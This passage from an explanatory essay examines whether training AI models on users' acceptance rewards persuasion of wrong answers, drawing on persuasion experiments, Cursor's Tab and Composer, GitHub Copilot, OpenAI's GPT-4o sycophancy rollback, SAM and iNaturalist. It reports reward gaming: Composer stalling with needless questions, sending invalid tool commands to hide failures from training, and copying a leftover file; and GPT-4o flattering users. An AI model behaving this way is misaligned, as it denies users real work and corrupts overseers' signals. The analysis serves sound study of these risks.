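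The hopeful view also needs extra persuasiveness to help right answers more than wrong ones, but here it helped wrong answers more. Replacing the human persuader with Claude raised accuracy by 4.4 points on questions where the persuader was right and lowered it by 7.3 points where the persuader was wrong. At these rates, an adviser that became as persuasive as Claude would improve people's answers overall if it were right more than about 62 per cent of the time, and worsen them if it were right less often. In both cases people would accept its answers more often, and the acceptance rate would rise more for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference may be partly a ceiling effect, since most people already had the right answer and few were left to persuade.

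Quiz takers became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, and most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. After people had confidently resisted one of its wrong arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. But half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, so people had far more chances to catch it than a clinician would have with a model that is right 95 times in 100.

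*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems shifted people's political attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

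Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in these conversations. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that accurate claims are little more persuasive than inaccurate ones when listeners can't check them. But political attitudes have no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that people would accept a false diagnosis as readily as a true one.

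The AI's lead over the debaters depended on length and speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, against their 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. A hospital could easily limit the length of its model's explanations, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as an expert debater.

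Among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decay does not correct a confirmed label, because the clinician records her verdict right after reading the report and the database keeps it even if she would decide differently a month later.

### One adviser or two opponents

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied persuasiveness directly. A judge had to answer a question about a story without seeing the story. In one arrangement, a single language model that had the text argued for an option the researchers assigned, which was correct half the time. In the other, two models with the text argued for opposite options. In both, the judge could see which quotations really appeared in the story.

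The models were made more persuasive by having them draft several arguments, from which a preference model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. With two debaters, more persuasive models led a language-model judge to more accurate answers, because this selection helped the debater defending the right option more. With a single adviser, it helped advisers defending the wrong option more, and the judge's accuracy fell.

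A predictor whose output goes to one confirmer resembles the single adviser, because nobody in the conversation has a reason to point out a missing or misleading quotation. Unlike the adviser, a predictor chooses its answer and is usually right more than half the time, so its confirmers would do better on average than these judges did. But when the predictor is wrong, the result gives no reason to expect more persuasive reports to be easier to reject.

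Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 88 per cent with two debaters. Judges did better than guessing even when the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, perhaps because they could question it and learn from its verified quotations. The experiment selected among drafts without training the debaters, and it covered one kind of reading question, so it gives limited support to using debate in training. For X-rays, the nearest equivalent would be a second model rewarded for arguing against the first model's finding.

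### How close these experiments come to confirmed labels

None of these teams updated a model on live human verdicts about answers that the model had chosen. Wen and colleagues came nearest. Their model chose its answers and people judged the final outputs, but the training rewards came from stand-ins for human judgment. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. A model can learn tricks that fool a stand-in but that people would notice, and those tricks don't help when people judge the outputs. Live verdicts would reward only what works on people, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so the model would have far fewer to learn from.

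| Experiment | How the model changed | Approval used to change it | Judge of the results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed labels, as with the X-rays | Training on acceptance | Live human verdicts, or a model of them | People | Chosen by the model |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Reinforcement learning | Modelled on stored human ratings | People | Chosen by the model |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Reinforcement learning | Two automatic tests that stand in for people | People | Chosen by the model |
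| Wei and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Live belief change in another model | Models | Assigned |
| Williams and colleagues | Repeated updates on ratings | Live ratings from simulated users | Models | Chosen by the model |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Selection among drafts, and fine-tuning | Modelled on people's belief changes, or taken from them directly | People | Assigned |
| Khan and colleagues | Selection among drafts | Modelled, without human ratings | Models and people | Assigned |
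| Liu and colleagues | No training | None | People | Assigned |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No training | None | People | Assigned |

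## Products that learn from users' acceptance

Those experiments did not update a model on live verdicts from people who had seen its output, but some companies already do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done this with two models. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the acceptances and rejections for the next update.

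Jain explains the reward with a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, whether or not they are correct. The X-ray clinician in the earlier examples accepts 40 per cent of wrong findings, so under this reward a model would gain 0.15 on average by showing her a finding that was certainly wrong.

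The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing nothing when the user's next edit was hard to predict. Programmers probably welcome that, and it doesn't require the model to persuade anyone.

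### Avoiding the verdict

Cursor's other model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks and writes messages to the user, so its style can vary more than Tab's. Companies train such models mainly in simulated coding sessions. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well but not the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real sessions. It collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor releases the new version if it passes automatic tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

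Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With real-time training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. In its post, Cursor gives no margins of error and doesn't say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. Response times also fell by 10.3 per cent, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

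Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made. The model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues do want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, nothing limited how often it asked. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward before the model stopped making many of the edits it should have made.

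Cursor has not published the formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being kept averages −0.2, so the model scores higher by asking a question. The user then sees fewer bad edits, but is no more likely to keep the ones she sees.

An X-ray model could do the same by asking for a repeat scan whenever an image was unclear. In the earlier example of 100 images, the model was right on 57 of the 60 clear ones and 22 of the 40 unclear ones. If the clinician accepts 95 per cent of right findings and 40 per cent of wrong ones, she accepts 83 per cent of all findings, but 92 per cent of those on clear images. A model that gave findings only for clear images would therefore raise its acceptance rate by nine points without becoming more accurate or more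 convincing. The hospital would notice this only if it counted the missing findings.

Composer also found a cruder way to avoid a bad score. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, such as the one for reading files. The model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes.

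### Why GitHub stopped relying on acceptance rate

GitHub's Copilot also suggests code while a programmer types. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. If programmers accepted a closing bracket 90 per cent of the time and a useful twenty-line function 40 per cent of the time, the bracket would score higher, though it saves only one keystroke.

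GitHub now also measures how many characters users accept and keep. This gives longer suggestions more credit and excludes code that a user accepts and then deletes. The new model raised that measure by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent. But rewarding length can also encourage padding. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions full of comments, notes for human readers that the computer ignores, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. Comments are the part of a completion that could most easily persuade a reader, but GitHub describes the problem as clutter and gives no evidence that the comments made people accept wrong code.

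GitHub describes the reward for this model in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, not users' acceptance. For a related model that suggests the next edit, GitHub uses another language model to grade suggestions during training. Users' verdicts matter later, when GitHub tests the most promising candidates on a small share of real requests and decides which to release. The company trains dozens of candidates a month, and once tested nearly thirty over a summer without finding one good enough to replace the current version. Choosing among them partly by acceptance could favour a persuasive model even if no single training run rewarded persuasion.

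The published figures suggest restraint has mattered more. The last column of the table is the product of the first two changes, assuming both are relative and the acceptance rate covers only the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
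| GitHub next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. But in the April release, users saw more suggestions and accepted a larger share of them. Either better or more convincing suggestions could explain the April result, but a short code edit leaves little room for persuasion.

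### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can vary its style much more. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

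ChatGPT's users can rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update added a reward based on these ratings to those already used in reinforcement learning. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

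A new reward can shift training toward flattery without being very large. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.14. If the main reward's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and reinforcement learning starts to reinforce flattery.

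OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. It gives them as one example among several changes and reports no experiment that repeated the training without them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post written soon after the rollback, is less cautious. It attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention the other changes. Together, the two accounts support the claim that users' approval contributed to the problem, but not that it was the main cause.

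OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but the checks required for release did not measure sycophancy. The automatic tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat performance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. Such trials use thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage patterns. If users approve of flattery, a trial based on their approval will favour a model that training has just made more flattering.

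After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers. In its shorter post, it said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction might catch advice that people come to regret, but it could miss flattery they continue to enjoy. In the experiment on personal conflicts described earlier, people were more willing to return to the sycophantic models.

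Much of this behaviour consisted of agreeing with what users already felt rather than trying to change their minds about a fact. The episode is therefore better evidence that training on approval can encourage sycophancy than that it makes models more persuasive about wrong answers.

### Labels with little room for rhetoric

Some systems that learn from people's corrections don't produce sentences. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), for example, outlines objects in images. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how professional annotators clicked on an object, SAM drew a *mask* covering it, and the annotators corrected the mask with a digital brush and eraser. The team retrained SAM six times during this first stage, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14.

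Labels can follow the prediction closely here too. To check the quality of SAM's automatically produced masks, the team asked annotators to improve about 50,000 of them. It then measured the overlap between each original mask and its corrected version, which is the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. The overlap was above 90 per cent for 94 per cent of the masks. Earlier studies had found an overlap of 85 to 91 per cent between different annotators, so most corrected masks were about as close to SAM's prediction as two people's masks are to each other, or closer.

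Mintun and colleagues take this as evidence that the masks were good, and separate human ratings support that view. But an annotator who starts from a finished mask may change only what looks clearly wrong. Nobody drew the same masks without seeing a finished one first, so it is unknown how much the starting masks influenced the annotators.

The training method for a later model is closer to copying accepted reports. In *SAM 3* (2025), annotators accept or reject proposed masks, and the team trains other AI models on these verdicts to do the same checks. SAM 3 then trains on the growing collection of masks and proposes new ones. If the checkers regularly miss a certain error, such as a badly drawn edge, the model could learn to repeat it. But a mask can't contain claims of certainty or invented evidence, so at most a neat boundary might look more trustworthy than a ragged one.

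On iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify photographs of wildlife, a model suggests species names. iNaturalist said in an early announcement that when someone chooses a suggestion that turns out to be wrong, the case becomes new training data. An earlier version of the model, trained on photographs uploaded up to May 2017, could identify 17,246 species and included the right one in its top ten suggestions about 78 per cent of the time.

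A name in a list can still influence people. One user complains in the forum thread *Problems with Computer Vision and new/inexperienced users* that nobody can tell whether a person recognised the species or just accepted the suggestion. If the site has thousands of photographs of one fly and very few of its relatives, the model may suggest that fly for its relatives too, and each user who agrees adds another wrong label. Retraining on those labels would preserve the error but would not teach the model to argue for it.

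Later corrections help only if there are enough of them. A commenter on iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa* reports correcting thousands of wasp and bee identifications over several months without seeing a clear improvement in the suggestions. This is one person's impression, and these insects are hard to tell apart in photographs.

### Are real users harder to fool?

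Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that these are harder to get away with. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and notice when it fails, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. They write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want".

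That condition assumes away much of the problem, because a reward based on users' reactions captures what they want only as far as they can tell whether they got it. Cursor discovered Composer's unnecessary questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, not through users' complaints. Simulations can be monitored too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature but instead recovered part of it from a leftover file, which Cursor's monitoring tools caught.

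The argument is strongest when mistakes show up quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, and code that crashes on its first run will probably not stay in place that long. But a security hole, or a fault that appears only with unusual data, can go unnoticed for months, and a reward for persistent edits would also reward the edit that introduced it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted wrong programs after running their own tests, because those tests missed the errors.

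A small extension of the acceptance score shows how much early discovery helps. Suppose an accepted output earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0, but an accepted output that turns out to be wrong before the next update loses k points instead. If a share d of accepted errors come to light in time, getting a wrong output accepted earns on average

1 − d × (1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 point (k = 1), persuading users to accept wrong outputs earns no net reward on average once half of the errors are discovered in time. If only 5 per cent are, the penalty would have to be 19 points to remove that reward. If discovery only cancels the point already earned (k = 0), persuasion still earns a net reward on average unless every error is discovered.

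Frequent updates leave users less time to find errors before a model is replaced. If Cursor releases a version every five hours, an error that a user finds after three weeks comes from a model about a hundred versions old. Cursor could still train on that information, but Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions makes training harder. They also expect future models to work for hours before asking for a response. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. But a large result is harder to inspect, and a user short of time may rely on the model's own summary of what it did. The model's wording could matter most in those cases.

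The clinician who confirms X-ray findings may never learn whether they were correct. If she accepts a false finding of pneumonia, the patient may take antibiotics and recover from a viral infection that would have cleared up anyway, which makes the finding seem correct. If she accepts a report that misses a small tumour, the error may surface years later at another hospital. Even a prompt follow-up scan corrects the score only if someone links its result to the original report before the developer trains the next model.
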